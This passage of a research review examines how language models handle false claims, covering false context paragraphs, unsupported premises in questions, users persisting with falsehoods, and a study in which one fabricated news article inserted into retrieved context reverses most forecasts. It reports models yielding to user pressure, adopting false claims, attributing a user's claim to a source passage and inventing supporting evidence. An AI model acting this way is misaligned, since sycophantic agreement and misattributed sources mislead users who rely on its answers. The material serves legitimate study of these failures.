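The table gives the results for the six reasoning models. The first two columns of figures show how often a model repeated the false answer from a false paragraph. The last column shows how often it gave the correct new answer after a true paragraph.

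| Model | Stable fact, false paragraph | Changed fact, false paragraph | Changed fact, true paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 76.4% | 75.2% | 68.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 94.0% | 88.9% | 83.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 91.3% | 86.1% | 78.5% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 87.2% | 86.2% | 80.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6% | 44.7% | 51.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 57.8% | 60.6% | 63.7% |

When given a false paragraph about a stable fact, the models gave the false answer in about 58% to 94% of cases. With a true paragraph they almost never did, which shows that the false paragraph caused the error. Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.3-70B, which do not write out reasoning, gave the false answer 95.1% and 81.2% of the time, respectively.

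The models did not know all of these facts. When given no paragraph, GPT-OSS-120B answered 57% of the stable questions correctly, and the other models for which Wallat and colleagues report this figure answered between 34% and 49% correctly. The researchers conclude that prior knowledge had little effect on whether a model accepted the paragraph. The DeepSeek model's results fit this conclusion, since it repeated the false answer 91.2% of the time when it had known the correct one and 95.4% when it had not. But GPT-OSS-120B was much less likely to repeat the false answer when it had known the correct one (43.0%, compared with 77.4% when it had not).

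The false paragraphs about changed facts most closely resemble a user's false claim about a recent event. The reasoning models accepted 44.7% to 88.9% of them and 51.5% to 83.2% of the true ones. GPT-OSS-120B's acceptance rates for false and true paragraphs differ by only three percentage points. Four of the six models repeated answers from false paragraphs more often than answers from true ones.

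Some of this was unavoidable, because a model with a 2024 cutoff has no training data on which team signed a player in 2025, and a well-written false paragraph contains few signs that it is false. The rates also count only whether a model's short answer matched the true or the false one. They leave out the brief explanation that the prompt also requested, where a model could have named the paragraph as its source. The rates therefore show how readily models adopt a false update, but not how often they would mention its source in a letter or report.

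### Changeability as a cue

Some facts can change, such as a player's team or a politician's office, while others, such as a person's birthplace, are fixed. In principle, a model could use this difference to decide when to trust the transcript, accepting news of a transfer but rejecting a different birthplace. The models in the table did not do this. Five of the six accepted false claims about fixed facts slightly more often than false claims about facts that can change.

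Earlier work also suggests that models don't follow the sensible pattern of accepting new claims more readily about facts that change over time. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models are harder to persuade about such facts, and that whether a fact changes predicts resistance more consistently than how well known it is. Jeripity Venkata measured change by the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry and found no such effect. But most of the questions in that study were about finished films and books, where edits reflect volunteer activity more than changes in the world.

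Wallat and colleagues checked the models' written reasoning to see whether they used a fact's changeability to decide what to trust. With the standard prompt, the models did this in 3% to 36% of cases involving changed facts and almost never for stable ones. The researchers then gave the models the current date and their training cutoff, and in a further test also asked them to consider whether the answer would change over time. With both additions, GPT-OSS-120B used such reasoning for about 60% of changed facts, up from 20%.

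The extra reasoning did not help the models recognise falsehoods. GPT-OSS-120B still repeated the false answer for 57.5% of stable facts. For changed facts, the additions made both GPT-OSS models more willing to accept updates of either kind.

| Model and paragraph about a changed fact | Standard prompt | With dates | With dates and a request to consider change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, true | 51.5% | 63.8% | 71.6% |
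| GPT-OSS-20B, false | 44.7% | 54.0% | 68.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, true | 63.7% | 70.6% | 74.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, false | 60.6% | 65.5% | 74.1% |

Bayes' rule explains why knowing how often a fact changes helps so little here. Players often move, which raises the prior probability that Soto has a new team, but it does so for the Mets and the White Sox alike. It also doesn't show whether the writer of a particular paragraph is reliable. Knowing how often a fact changes is therefore useful mainly for rejecting false claims about stable facts, and the models hardly used it for that.

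The same limit applies to Tarvolex. Manufacturers sometimes withdraw medicines, so a model that checks only whether a medicine's availability can change has a reason to accept the user's claim that Tarvolex was withdrawn and no reason to doubt it.

### Noticing a conflict without acting on it

To find where the reasoning failed, Wallat and colleagues examined 1,000 stable facts paired with false paragraphs. The model had answered correctly on half of these facts without help. A second model judged whether each written explanation mentioned the conflict, identified the fact as fixed or changeable, and based the answer on that.

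| Step, for stable facts with false paragraphs | Qwen-3-8B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the conflict | 16.8% | 42.3% |
| Recognised whether the fact can change | 16.9% | 79.0% |
| Used that to decide | 3.1% | 3.5% |

The smaller model's written reasoning usually did not identify any conflict between the paragraph and what the model had learned. The larger model's reasoning identified far more conflicts and usually identified whether the fact could change, but it almost never used this as a reason to reject the paragraph. When a fact had changed and the paragraph was true, the larger model's reasoning used changeability in 62.9% of cases, so the model could apply the idea when it favoured the new information. The comparison covers only two models from different developers, so size alone may not explain the gap. Written reasoning is also an imperfect record of how a model reaches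 its answer.

Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, found a similar gap in more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. They gave five models multiple-choice questions that all of them could answer reliably without help, along with a document supporting a wrong answer. Only about a third of the answers mentioned that the document conflicted with what the model knew. The most common failure was what the researchers call silent adoption, in which the model follows the document and shows no sign of noticing a conflict. Some answers, especially from the Gemini and Qwen models, mentioned the conflict but still adopted the false claim.

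Gemini and the two open models also mentioned the conflict substantially more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user. Chat services often hide the reasoning, so the user would not see the doubt. Claude, by contrast, mentioned the conflict far more often in its explanation. Models that mentioned the conflict to the user were much more likely to keep the correct answer, although mentioning it may not have been the cause.

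The researchers also embedded false documents in realistic requests, ranging from personal notes to official leaflets. Claude Sonnet 5 refused the higher-stakes requests more often than the other models did. GPT-5.4 usually complied, and when it did, it corrected the false claim more often than the others. Both responses require the model to have learned the correct fact. A model that has learned nothing about Tarvolex would instead have to detect that it cannot confirm the claimed withdrawal.

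## When models challenge a false statement and when they go along with it

A model may answer a direct question correctly and then accept a contradictory claim that the user mentions in passing. Whether it objects depends on what it knows, how the user words the falsehood, whether the task relies on it, and how hard the user insists.

### Accommodation

David Lewis explained accommodation by comparing a conversation to a baseball game with a running score. The score of a conversation includes everything the participants currently take for granted. In baseball, fixed rules determine the score, but in conversation the score tends to adjust so that whatever someone has just said counts as acceptable. If a colleague says "My sister's train is late", listeners who had never heard of a sister add her to what everyone takes for granted, and the conversation continues as though they had known about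 her from the start. A listener can block accommodation by objecting at once ("What sister?").

Accommodation saves a great deal of time, and it is fairly safe among people because listeners also track whether a speaker is likely to be honest and well informed, which psychologists call epistemic vigilance. They would question an implausible claim, such as a colleague's mention of a sister on Mars. A model has less basis for vigilance because it usually has no information about the speaker, and the models that Ashkinaze and colleagues tested made little use of a source's reliability even when they could judge it.

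Users often want a model to go along with what they say, however. In *Premises, Problems, and the Conversational Blind Spot of Language Models*, Larson complains of the opposite fault, that a model keeps reopening a premise after the user has moved on to its consequences. Someone who asks what follows from a diagnosis does not want to hear again that the diagnosis might be wrong. The essay is commentary, not measurement, but the problem it describes is real. A model that questioned every premise would be tiresome to use, and most premises are true.

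### Premises that supply what the answer needs

In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Naveen Madiraju of Google tested whether a model is less likely to question a premise that it can use. Each test item paired an arithmetic word problem from a public collection with a question that the problem did not give enough information to answer. Madiraju then added a premise that was not in the problem.

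In one item, a person called Jones has 14 objects to sell, and the problem gives no price. Two versions of the question asked for the total in dollars, each starting with a premise that the problem doesn't support. The first began "Given that Jones was born in Ohio", and the model replied that the problem contained no financial information, so nobody could determine the total. The second began "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", which made a calculation possible, and the model answered $42 without mentioning that the price came only from the question.

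Madiraju varied whether the premise was usable and whether it concerned a person in the problem or someone the problem never mentioned. Each of the four combinations had 150 items, and four open models answered all of them. A program searched the responses for statements that the question was unanswerable and, separately, for an answer. A response could contain both, so the two rates can add up to more than 100%. The following results are for premises about a person in the problem.

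| Model | Called it unanswerable, useless premise | Called it unanswerable, usable premise | Gave an answer, useless premise | Gave an answer, usable premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 85.3% | 55.3% | 36.7% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67.3% | 47.3% | 46.7% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.7% | 74.0% | 18.7% | 40.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 90.7% | 78.7% | 23.3% | 48.7% |

Across all combinations, a usable premise lowered the objection rate by 8 to 30 percentage points and raised the answer rate by 9 to 37 points. All 16 comparisons remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The drop in objections was smaller in the larger model of each family, although the largest model also ran on different software and at lower numerical precision. The larger models still objected to most of the usable premises, but the largest answered about twice as often when the premise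 was usable as when it was not.

Madiraju found a similar pattern when comparing questions that asked for a missing fact with versions that asserted it. Gemma-4-E2B called the first kind unanswerable 86.7% of the time and the second kind 48.7% of the time. Its rate fell by a similar amount on questions about encyclopedia passages, while the two Qwen models objected to nearly all of those questions in both forms.

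Some answers about the passages also wrongly attributed the user's claim to the passage. When a user's question stated that the Normans recorded 24 charters a year, a model began its calculation with "The passage states", although the passage contained no such claim. The equivalent in the Tarvolex example would be a letter reporting that the regulator had announced the withdrawal, when the only source was the user.

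Madiraju cautions that the premises in the main experiment were unsupported but not shown to be false, and that computing $42 is legitimate conditional reasoning if the user wants an answer that depends on the stated price. The experiment therefore shows that models check mainly when information is missing, and much less when the user has filled the gap with an unsupported claim, but it doesn't show that they failed to make a check they were supposed to make.

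This defence doesn't cover another of Madiraju's tests, in which the problem contained enough information to show that the inserted value was wrong. Madiraju took worked solutions and either deleted an intermediate number or replaced it with an incorrect one, then had Gemma-4-E2B finish the work. The model still reached the right answer 97.9% of the time when a number was missing late in the solution, but only 34.5% of the time when a wrong number was in the same place. It pointed out the wrong numbers in only about a third of cases.

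The user who asks for the Tarvolex letter supplies the drug's name, the event and the reason for it, which is enough for the model to write the letter. If the user had instead asked why the manufacturer withdrew Tarvolex, the model would have had to find a reason, and failing to find one might have led it to admit that it had no record of the drug. Madiraju's results make this prediction plausible, but they come from four fairly small models doing arithmetic and may not apply to a letter about medicines.

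Telling a model to check the question before answering can make it perform worse. Madiraju instructed Gemma-4-E2B to label each question "answer", "ask" or "reject" before responding. Its accuracy on questions that had answers fell from 60.8% to 39.2%, and the share of self-contradictory questions it correctly rejected fell from 30% to 5%. This result comes from one prompt and one small model, so it does not show that such instructions always fail. Checking every presupposition has drawbacks even when it works.

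Using a separate model to check solutions helped a little. When the largest model judged finished solutions, it rejected 29.3% of those containing an invented fact and 2% of the intact ones. The three smaller judges rejected solutions with invented facts no more often than those with deleted steps, and two of them approved nearly everything.

### Whether reasoning helps

Models that write out their reasoning before answering have more chances to notice a false presupposition. Sathyanathan and colleagues measured the benefit with their 13,000 claims, each worded at five strengths. They counted a response as accurate if it agreed with a true claim or disagreed with a false one. The table compares each model's accuracy with reasoning off, or at its lowest setting, and with reasoning on, averaged over the five strengths.

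| Model | False claims, reasoning off or minimal | False claims, reasoning on | True claims, reasoning off or minimal | True claims, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 45.1% | 58.1% | 64.2% | 75.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 54.7% | 67.2% | 76.8% | 69.8% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 59.7% | 66.3% | 80.0% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 63.3% | 68.3% | 74.3% | 74.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.6% | 73.2% | 70.4% | 82.8% |
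| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6% | 73.7% | 87.2% | 86.2% |

With reasoning on, the models still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims. They failed to challenge 37% to 70% when the prompt used the strongest wording, which demanded an article with citations. Overall accuracy, which also includes a few partly true claims, rose by 2 to 11 points.

Reasoning improved GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on both true and false claims. In the two Qwen models, it improved accuracy on false claims but reduced it on true ones, so part of the apparent gain came from agreeing less often in general. Qwen 3 8B gained 12.5 points on false claims and lost 7 on true ones.

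Reasoning also led the models to give fewer neutral responses, and Sathyanathan and colleagues found the responses more confident and persuasive in tone, whether the claims were true or false. A wrong answer from a reasoning model may therefore be more likely to convince the user.

To see how reasoning went wrong, the researchers read 240 cases in which GPT-OSS-20B or Qwen 3 32B supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model expressed uncertainty in its written reasoning. In most of these, it made a small factual error while collecting evidence for the claim, then built on it until the conclusion looked well supported. In 43% of the 240 cases, the model's reasoning selected favourable evidence, left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts. About 12% involved invented evidence, nearly always when the user had requested an article or report.

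The researchers suggest that a presupposition reveals what the user believes, and that a model may treat agreement as what the user wants. Training models to reach one definite answer could make this worse. A model can often detect a mistake in mathematics because the later steps stop working, but a false statement about health or history seldom causes such obvious problems. These explanations are plausible, but the study did not test them directly. It covered models available in December 2025.

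### Misremembered films

People often misremember films. In *What About the Scene With the Hitler Reference?*, Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025) tested how models respond to a friendly user who makes this mistake. In a preliminary experiment, they chatted briefly with 12 models about each of 1,000 highly rated films. After a few questions about favourite characters and scenes, the user asked about "the scene with the Hitler reference", then explained in a further message that they meant a scene with an explicit reference to Hitler.

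About 12% of the films contain such a reference. On average, the models confirmed one in 41% of the films after the first message and in 53% by the end of the second. GPT-5's rate rose from 46% to 68%. *Good Will Hunting* has no such scene, but a GPT model described a plausible one.

Claude Opus 4 confirmed a reference in 9% of the films, and Claude Sonnet 4 in 7%. If the estimated true share of 12% is right, both models must have failed to confirm some real references. The measure cannot distinguish good judgement from a general reluctance to agree, and a model that contradicted every user would score 0%.

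The main experiment, HAUNT, reduces this difficulty by using falsehoods that the model should recognise. The model first writes two true and two false statements about each of 1,000 films and 1,000 novels. It then receives statements without their labels and marks each one true, false or unknown. Finally, in a conversation about the film or novel, the user presents the model's two false statements as favourite scenes.

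Excluding "unknown" responses, the models correctly labelled between 92% and 99% of their own statements about films. But in the conversation, DeepSeek Reasoner accepted 64.6% of its own falsehoods about films, and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 58.7%. GPT-5 accepted 13.3%, Grok 4 accepted 11.2%, and Claude Opus 4 accepted very few. The order was much the same for novels.

Knowledge of the plots does not explain these differences. Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek were each about 91% accurate on the film statements from all five models, but Gemini and DeepSeek accepted their own falsehoods more than five times as often as Grok when a user presented them as happy memories. Gemini told one user that an invented scene from the Indian comedy *3 Idiots* was "a fantastic choice" and explained why it was so satisfying. When a user mentioned a scene in which the hero of *The Shawshank Redemption* is recaptured,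 GPT-5 replied that no such scene exists and described the real ending.

HAUNT has no independent record of what happens in each film, so a statement that a model wrote as a falsehood could occasionally be true, and a model would then be right to accept it. This probably accounts for few of the failures, because most of the falsehoods a model accepted were ones it had also marked false in the second step.

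GPT-5 accepted far fewer of the falsehoods it had written itself than of the invented Hitler references. This may be because a model that has written a false version of a plot has usually learned the true version, which contradicts it. The model would need to have learned the whole script to rule out a passing mention of Hitler. An invented news event after the training cutoff is more like the Hitler reference, since nothing the model has learned contradicts it directly.

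Dutta, Dutta and colleagues (2026) published an expanded version of the study under the same title. It added six open models, which did significantly worse than the strongest commercial ones.

### Repeating a falsehood

In these film conversations, the user mentions a falsehood once or twice. Marvin Slepian and colleagues at the University of Arizona studied what happens when the user persists. Their study appeared in *Scientific Reports* on 1 September 2026, but the seven models it tested are old. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and the newest, DeepSeek-R1, came out in January 2025.

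According to Digital Trends, the researchers wrote 100 false statements, ranging from obvious nonsense to obscure matters, and repeated each one up to 50 times in the same conversation. One of the simpler statements was that a square has five sides. GPT-3.5 affirmed false statements in 12.3% of its responses. Centrum.cz's *ChatGPT a další chatboty mají znepokojivou slabinu* gives 3.1% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 1.4% for Llama 3 70B, 1.0% for DeepSeek-R1, 0.9% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.5% for GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate, 0.08%.

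Hedrih (2026) makes clear in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* that these percentages are shares of responses, not of statements. With 100 statements and 50 repetitions, each model gave 5,000 responses, so Claude's rate corresponds to four affirmations and GPT-3.5's to about 615. GPT-3.5 initially rejected 96 of the 100 false statements but accepted 18 after 50 repetitions.

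Financial Express' *Why AI still gets things wrong, even when it sounds confident* reports that in 34 of the 100 conversations, GPT-3.5 rejected a statement, accepted it and then rejected it again. Slepian and colleagues call this reverberation. The answer a user got could therefore depend on when they stopped.

Repeating a claim adds no evidence for it, so a model should respond to the fiftieth message as it did to the first. Six of the seven models came reasonably close to this standard. It may have helped that each refusal stays in the transcript, so a model that has rejected a claim ten times is continuing a text in which it has always rejected it. Once a model had accepted the claim, the same mechanism would make it more likely to keep accepting it.

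The result is less reassuring for recent news, because all seven models were more likely to accept falsehoods about obscure subjects, and recent events are an extreme example of these.

The researchers also tried arguing, which Centrum.cz describes as adding false citations, seemingly logical reasons and an urgent tone. Claude's rate rose from 0.08% to 3.5%, while GPT-3.5's fell from 12.3% to 2.6%. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.0% to 22.2%, but Kelley, in *Study*, the university's own announcement, attributes this mostly to sarcastic replies that the researchers could not classify reliably.

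### Disputing a correct answer

Researchers at University College London asked 15 models about climate science and then disputed the models' correct answers. They did the study for UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and science. UNESCO and the university presented the report, *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, at the COP31 climate summit in Turkey in November 2026.

IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* reports that models answered about 90% of straightforward questions correctly. When users repeatedly disputed those answers, accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points. All 15 models eventually agreed with false claims. Some first explained the science correctly, then endorsed the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change.

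Press reports disagree about how quickly the models gave in. Hindustan Times' *Most AI models abandon climate facts at 1st sign of user pushback* says that models moved away from correct facts eight times out of ten when users mildly disagreed. If that meant eight in ten of all correct answers, accuracy would have fallen by about 70 points, roughly twice the reported drop. IBTimes UK's version fits the other figures better. It says that eight in ten of the answers that changed from right to wrong did so at the first mild objection. On that reading, a single objection turned roughly a quarter of all answers from right to wrong, and further insistence changed less than another tenth.

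The loss is much greater than the Arizona study found for simple repetition, although the figures measure different things. The Arizona researchers counted every affirmation over a long conversation in which the user asserted a falsehood, while the London researchers measured how many answers were still correct after the user objected to them. An objection may also be more persuasive than a repeated assertion, because it suggests that the model's own answer contained a mistake. People who write "that's wrong" to a model are often right, and a model that has learned this may give in even when the user is wrong.

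IBTimes UK reports that the researchers attribute the behaviour partly to training that rewards responses users find agreeable and validating. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* compared models before and after extra training to sound warmer. When users added a wrong belief to a question, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France, the warm models had an error rate 11 percentage points higher than the originals, or 12.1 points higher if the user also expressed emotion. But the warm models were already 6.8 points worse on plain questions, so only about four or five points of the difference involve the user's beliefs.

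### After a model gives in

A model that has accepted a falsehood may still be able to give the right answer. Digital Trends reports that in the Arizona study, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 corrected all their earlier errors when given a fresh chance to reconsider. GPT-3.5 corrected 32% of its errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had made only four errors and corrected none of them.

The meaning of these results depends on what the models were given at the second attempt. According to Centrum.cz, the researchers repeated the question together with correct information, a detail missing from the other accounts. If so, the models showed that they would accept a correction, which is less impressive than finding the mistake themselves, because a model that simply agreed with whatever it had read last would also pass.

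Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, examined recovery in more detail. They started with 1,500 factual questions and kept only those a model answered correctly in two different wordings. A user then proposed a plausible wrong answer for up to four turns, first contradicting the model, then asserting the wrong answer confidently, then insisting, and finally appealing to an authority. As soon as the model adopted the wrong answer, the researchers saved the transcript and tried several ways of continuing it.

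Many of the small models went along with the false statement on nearly every question they had previously answered correctly. Llama 3.2 3B did so 95.8% of the time. Within the Qwen 3.5 family, the rate fell from 89.7% for the smallest model to 55.4% for the largest.

The models' later answers varied much more. With the conversation still in the transcript, Llama 3.2 3B correctly answered only 8% of the questions on which it had given in, compared with 89% in a fresh conversation. A seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 gave in almost as often as Llama, at 92.5%, but afterwards answered all of those questions correctly, even with the conversation still in the transcript.

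The first comparison changed both the history and the wording of the final question. The researchers therefore ran a stricter test on 46 cases in which Llama had given in. Each time, they told the model to answer from its own knowledge and disregard earlier claims. It answered 16 correctly with the full history, and 42 when the history held only the original question and a neutral acknowledgment. So telling the model to ignore earlier claims often failed while those claims remained in the transcript.

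This was mainly a weakness of the one Llama model. The differences for the Qwen and DeepSeek models were not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Larger models running on outside services gave in 87 times. They later answered 79 of those questions correctly with the earlier conversation retained, and 75 in a new one. Starting a new conversation helps when earlier text is misleading a model, but many models can recover without one.

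Models also fail to recover in different ways. In 126 cases from several models, all with the full history, the models answered correctly in 68, declined to answer or hedged in 36, and repeated the false claim in only 20. A hedged answer may leave the user without the information but is much less likely to mislead.

In all these tests, the model can recover only if it has learned the correct answer. In the Tarvolex example, the model would have no correct answer to recover in a new session.

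### Evidence and insistence

A model that changes its answer isn't necessarily being sycophantic. *BASIL* (2025) points out that the user's message may contain valid evidence, so the model may be updating rationally. Counting only changes from right to wrong avoids part of this problem, but it requires researchers to know the right answer and ignores smaller shifts in confidence.

Existing tests can mistake valid corrections for sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026) examines SYCON Bench, which records whether a model changes its position over five rounds of scripted disagreement. In scenarios where a correction was warranted, 14 of the 25 changes that SYCON Bench recorded were correct updates. In a comparison with SycEval, a test that uses a single scripted objection, 9 of 40 responses marked as sycophantic were valid corrections. Such tests still measure how stable an answer is, but a stable answer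 can be wrong. Training a model simply to change its mind less often would make it worse at accepting corrections.

*SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) tests whether assistants can accept correct suggestions while resisting incorrect ones, an ability Sinha calls correction selectivity. The benchmark has 600 multiple-choice items across eight subjects and applies three kinds of pressure: an expression of doubt, an appeal to authority and an explicit wrong suggestion. Seven widely used assistants varied substantially, and willingness to change an answer did not by itself make an assistant selective.

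A simple way to express the idea is

selectivity = P(accept | the suggestion is correct) − P(accept | the suggestion is wrong)

in the same notation as Bayes' rule. Suppose that one assistant accepts 90% of correct suggestions and 80% of wrong ones, while another accepts 60% and 10%. The first is more willing to learn from the user, but its selectivity is only 10 points, compared with 50 for the second.

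The difference also affects how much a user can learn from the assistant's agreement. If half of the user's suggestions are correct, a suggestion that the first assistant agrees with has a 90 ÷ (90 + 80), or 53%, chance of being correct, barely above the 50% chance it had beforehand. Agreement from the second assistant raises the chance to 60 ÷ (60 + 10), or 86%. These numbers are invented, but they show why agreement from an assistant that agrees with nearly everything gives users very little information.

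Models are somewhat selective about when they accept a user's suggestion. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that they were more likely to do so when their original answer had been wrong, and that written reasoning protected correct answers better than incorrect ones. A rational listener who was less confident in its wrong answers would show both patterns. Models still abandoned many correct answers, and appeals to authority made them give way more often whether their first answer had been right or wrong.

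Sustained persuasion can overwhelm that selectivity. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues tested models in conversations where a persuader argued for or against the correct answer. After sustained misleading arguments, GPT-4o answered only 27.32% of a set of difficult knowledge questions correctly. GPT-4o is now an old model, and clever arguments are a harder test than bare insistence because they may change a reasonable listener's mind.

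A model also has to recognise good evidence. In the UNESCO study, even the strongest models were only 71% to 77% accurate when judging whether new evidence supported or contradicted an established claim about the climate. A model trained to ignore insistence could therefore still misread the evidence it is given.

For events after the training cutoff, a model's own knowledge gives it almost no help in telling true claims from false ones. In experiments by Wallat and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B accepted true and false paragraphs about changed facts at nearly the same rate. To do better, a model has to rely on the evidence that accompanies the claim.

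Suppose the model tells the user at the medical practice that it cannot confirm the Tarvolex withdrawal, and the user replies, "It was definitely withdrawn, I'm certain." The user has given the model no new evidence, so the letter should keep its blank for the official notice. If the user instead pastes in a notice with a date, a reference number and instructions for patients, the model has a reason to fill in the blank and name the notice as its source, although it still cannot verify that the notice is genuine.

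## Invented news about events after the training cutoff

Claims about events after the training cutoff are the hardest kind to check because the model learned nothing about those events in training. If the user at the medical practice pastes in a notice of the Tarvolex withdrawal, the model has more text to judge but still no learned fact to compare it with.

Having no record of a claimed event after the training cutoff also doesn't help a model judge whether it happened. Suppose a model learns of 95% of prominent events before its cutoff. The chance that it has no record of one is 5% if the event happened and 100% if it did not, a likelihood ratio of 0.05. By Bayes' rule, if the odds were even beforehand, the probability that the event happened falls to about 5%. For an event after the cutoff, the chance of having no record is 100% in both cases, so the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change.

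### What a model can still judge by

A model can still consider what it generally knows about the people and institutions involved, how plausible the story is and how it is written. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examined which of these OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini reported using. The model's training cutoff is October 2023.

The researchers first asked GPT-4o-mini about 20 events, including when each had happened and what specific facts it could recall. They kept the eight for which it reported no reliable knowledge, among them the 2024 Paris Olympics and the March 2024 bridge collapse in Baltimore. They then showed it 800 false claims about these events, written by another model. GPT-4o-mini labeled each claim true, false or uncertain and chose one of four bases for the label.

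| Basis the model named | Number of false claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No reliable basis | 398 | 49.8% |
| General knowledge of the topic | 370 | 46.3% |
| Resemblance to a known conspiracy theory | 31 | 3.9% |
| Specific facts from training | 1 | 0.1% |

A model can use general knowledge to reject some claims about events after its training cutoff. For example, it can reject a claim that the World Economic Forum implants microchips in people without information about the Forum's January 2024 meeting. GPT-4o-mini's average confidence was 4.36 out of 5 when it cited general knowledge as its basis and 2.31 when it cited no reliable basis.

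These shares depend on which events the researchers chose, so they are not general rates. The model reported no basis for its verdicts on only 17% of the claims about the World Economic Forum, which had attracted conspiracy theories long before the cutoff, compared with between 55% and 63% for the Olympics, the bridge and two other events. For their main experiment, Guo and colleagues selected 240 of the claims, with equal numbers from each event and each way of generating them. The model had reported no basis for 108 of these and general knowledge for 122, but that split also reflects the design. The bases are also self-reported, and may not be what produced the model's verdicts.

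The distinction predicted how the model rated the claims. GPT-4o-mini, answering as 50 simulated American adults, rated the believability of the 240 false claims and 40 true ones about the same events on a scale from 1 to 7. The true claims averaged 4.03. False claims that the model could assess from general knowledge averaged 1.27 points lower, but those it had no basis for assessing averaged only 0.28 points lower. The Tarvolex withdrawal would probably belong in the second group, since nothing about it is implausible.

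A later cutoff does not always solve the problem. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash has a cutoff of January 2025, after the 2024 events in the study, yet it reported no reliable basis for 105 of the 240 false claims. The claims had never circulated, so even training data that covered an event might not have contained anything that ruled out an invented detail.

Writing style is also a weak guide to whether news is real. In *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, Lai (2026) asked four models to classify articles as real or fake from the text alone. The rate at which GPT-5.2 called genuine stories fake was 8.8 percentage points higher for entertainment than for hard news, and the gap for DeepSeek-V3.2 was 10.1 points. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no comparable difference. Rewriting the entertainment stories in the style of hard news changed the verdicts only slightly and inconsistently,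 so the subject seems to have mattered independently of the wording. In a sample of the errors, Lai found that models tended to treat claims about private lives as impossible to verify. The articles came from a collection published in 2020, so the models could have learned about some of the stories in training.

### An invented article in a forecast

Forecasting makes the effect of invented news easy to measure, because researchers can compare the number a model predicts before and after it reads the news. A forecasting system searches recent news, adds the articles it finds to the transcript and asks a model to predict something, such as a share price or an election result. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, published in November 2026, Zeyu Zhang and Bradly Stadie of Northwestern University tested what happens when one of those articles is false.

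Zhang and Stadie used 183 questions about share prices, such as how Disney's shares would move over the next five days. Another 308 yes-or-no questions about sport, politics and economic statistics came from prediction markets and other forecasting platforms. Each question had a fixed date between February and August 2026, and the models received genuine news from the two weeks before it. To confirm that the models had not learned about this period, Zhang and Stadie asked each of them about 20 dated events from 2026 without supplying any news. All five models answered "unknown" every time.

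For each question, a model that was not being tested wrote a false news report supporting one direction. The reports about shares described an invented event but gave no share price or forecast, so the tested model had to work out the implication itself. The researchers searched the web for any real report of the event and read every false report before using it. They then placed the false report above four genuine passages.

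Their main measure, the reversal rate, covers only cases in which the original forecast disagreed with the false article:

reversal rate = P(new forecast agrees with the article | original forecast opposed it)

| Model | Share-price forecasts reversed | Prediction-market forecasts reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 83.4% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.6 | 87.3% | 76.7% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 75.0% | 72.8% |
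| Grok 4.20 | 96.6% | 73.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.8% | Not tested |

The combined rate was 82% for share prices (the first three models in the table) and 74% for prediction-market questions (the first four). Grok answered only 100 of the share-price questions. Some forecasts change direction by chance. When the researchers reran the share-price questions without the false article, 17% of the opposed forecasts reversed. The rate was 5% for prediction-market questions when the article was absent from the model's transcript.

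The false article reversed 88% of the political forecasts it contradicted and 83% of those about economic statistics, but only 51% of those about sport.

The researchers rebuilt a forecasting system that xAI uses, which averages eight forecasts from Grok. On one of the Disney questions, the average was a rise of 1.4% over five days when the system received only genuine news. When the researchers added an invented report that an American regulator had fined Disney $2.5 billion over its streaming business, the average became a fall of 2.4%. One of the eight forecasts listed the fine with genuine items, including problems with a patent and hot weather at the company's Florida parks, as though all were equally well established.

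### The comparison with genuine articles

Any new article might change a forecast, so Zhang and Stadie also placed genuine articles in the same position. These articles had no intended direction, so the researchers counted changes of decision in either direction. On share prices, genuine articles changed 22% of decisions and false ones changed 64%. On the prediction-market questions, genuine articles changed 17% and false ones 52%. The typical share-price forecast moved by 0.2 percentage points after a genuine article and by 1 point after a false one.

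This rules out the mere addition of a document as the main cause. But the false articles reported dramatic events chosen to bear directly on the question, while the genuine ones were ordinary recent news that the system had not already retrieved, so the result doesn't show that models favor false news over true news. A real $2.5 billion fine might have moved the Disney forecast just as far, and that change would have been reasonable.

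The harm depends on whether the article predicts the right direction. The share of forecasts that were correct about a rise or fall dropped from 50% to 15% when the article's direction turned out to be wrong, and rose from 46% to 86% when it turned out to be right. These effects nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy went from 48% to 52%, a difference within the range of chance. Average accuracy alone would therefore not reveal that the forecasts now followed an invented story.

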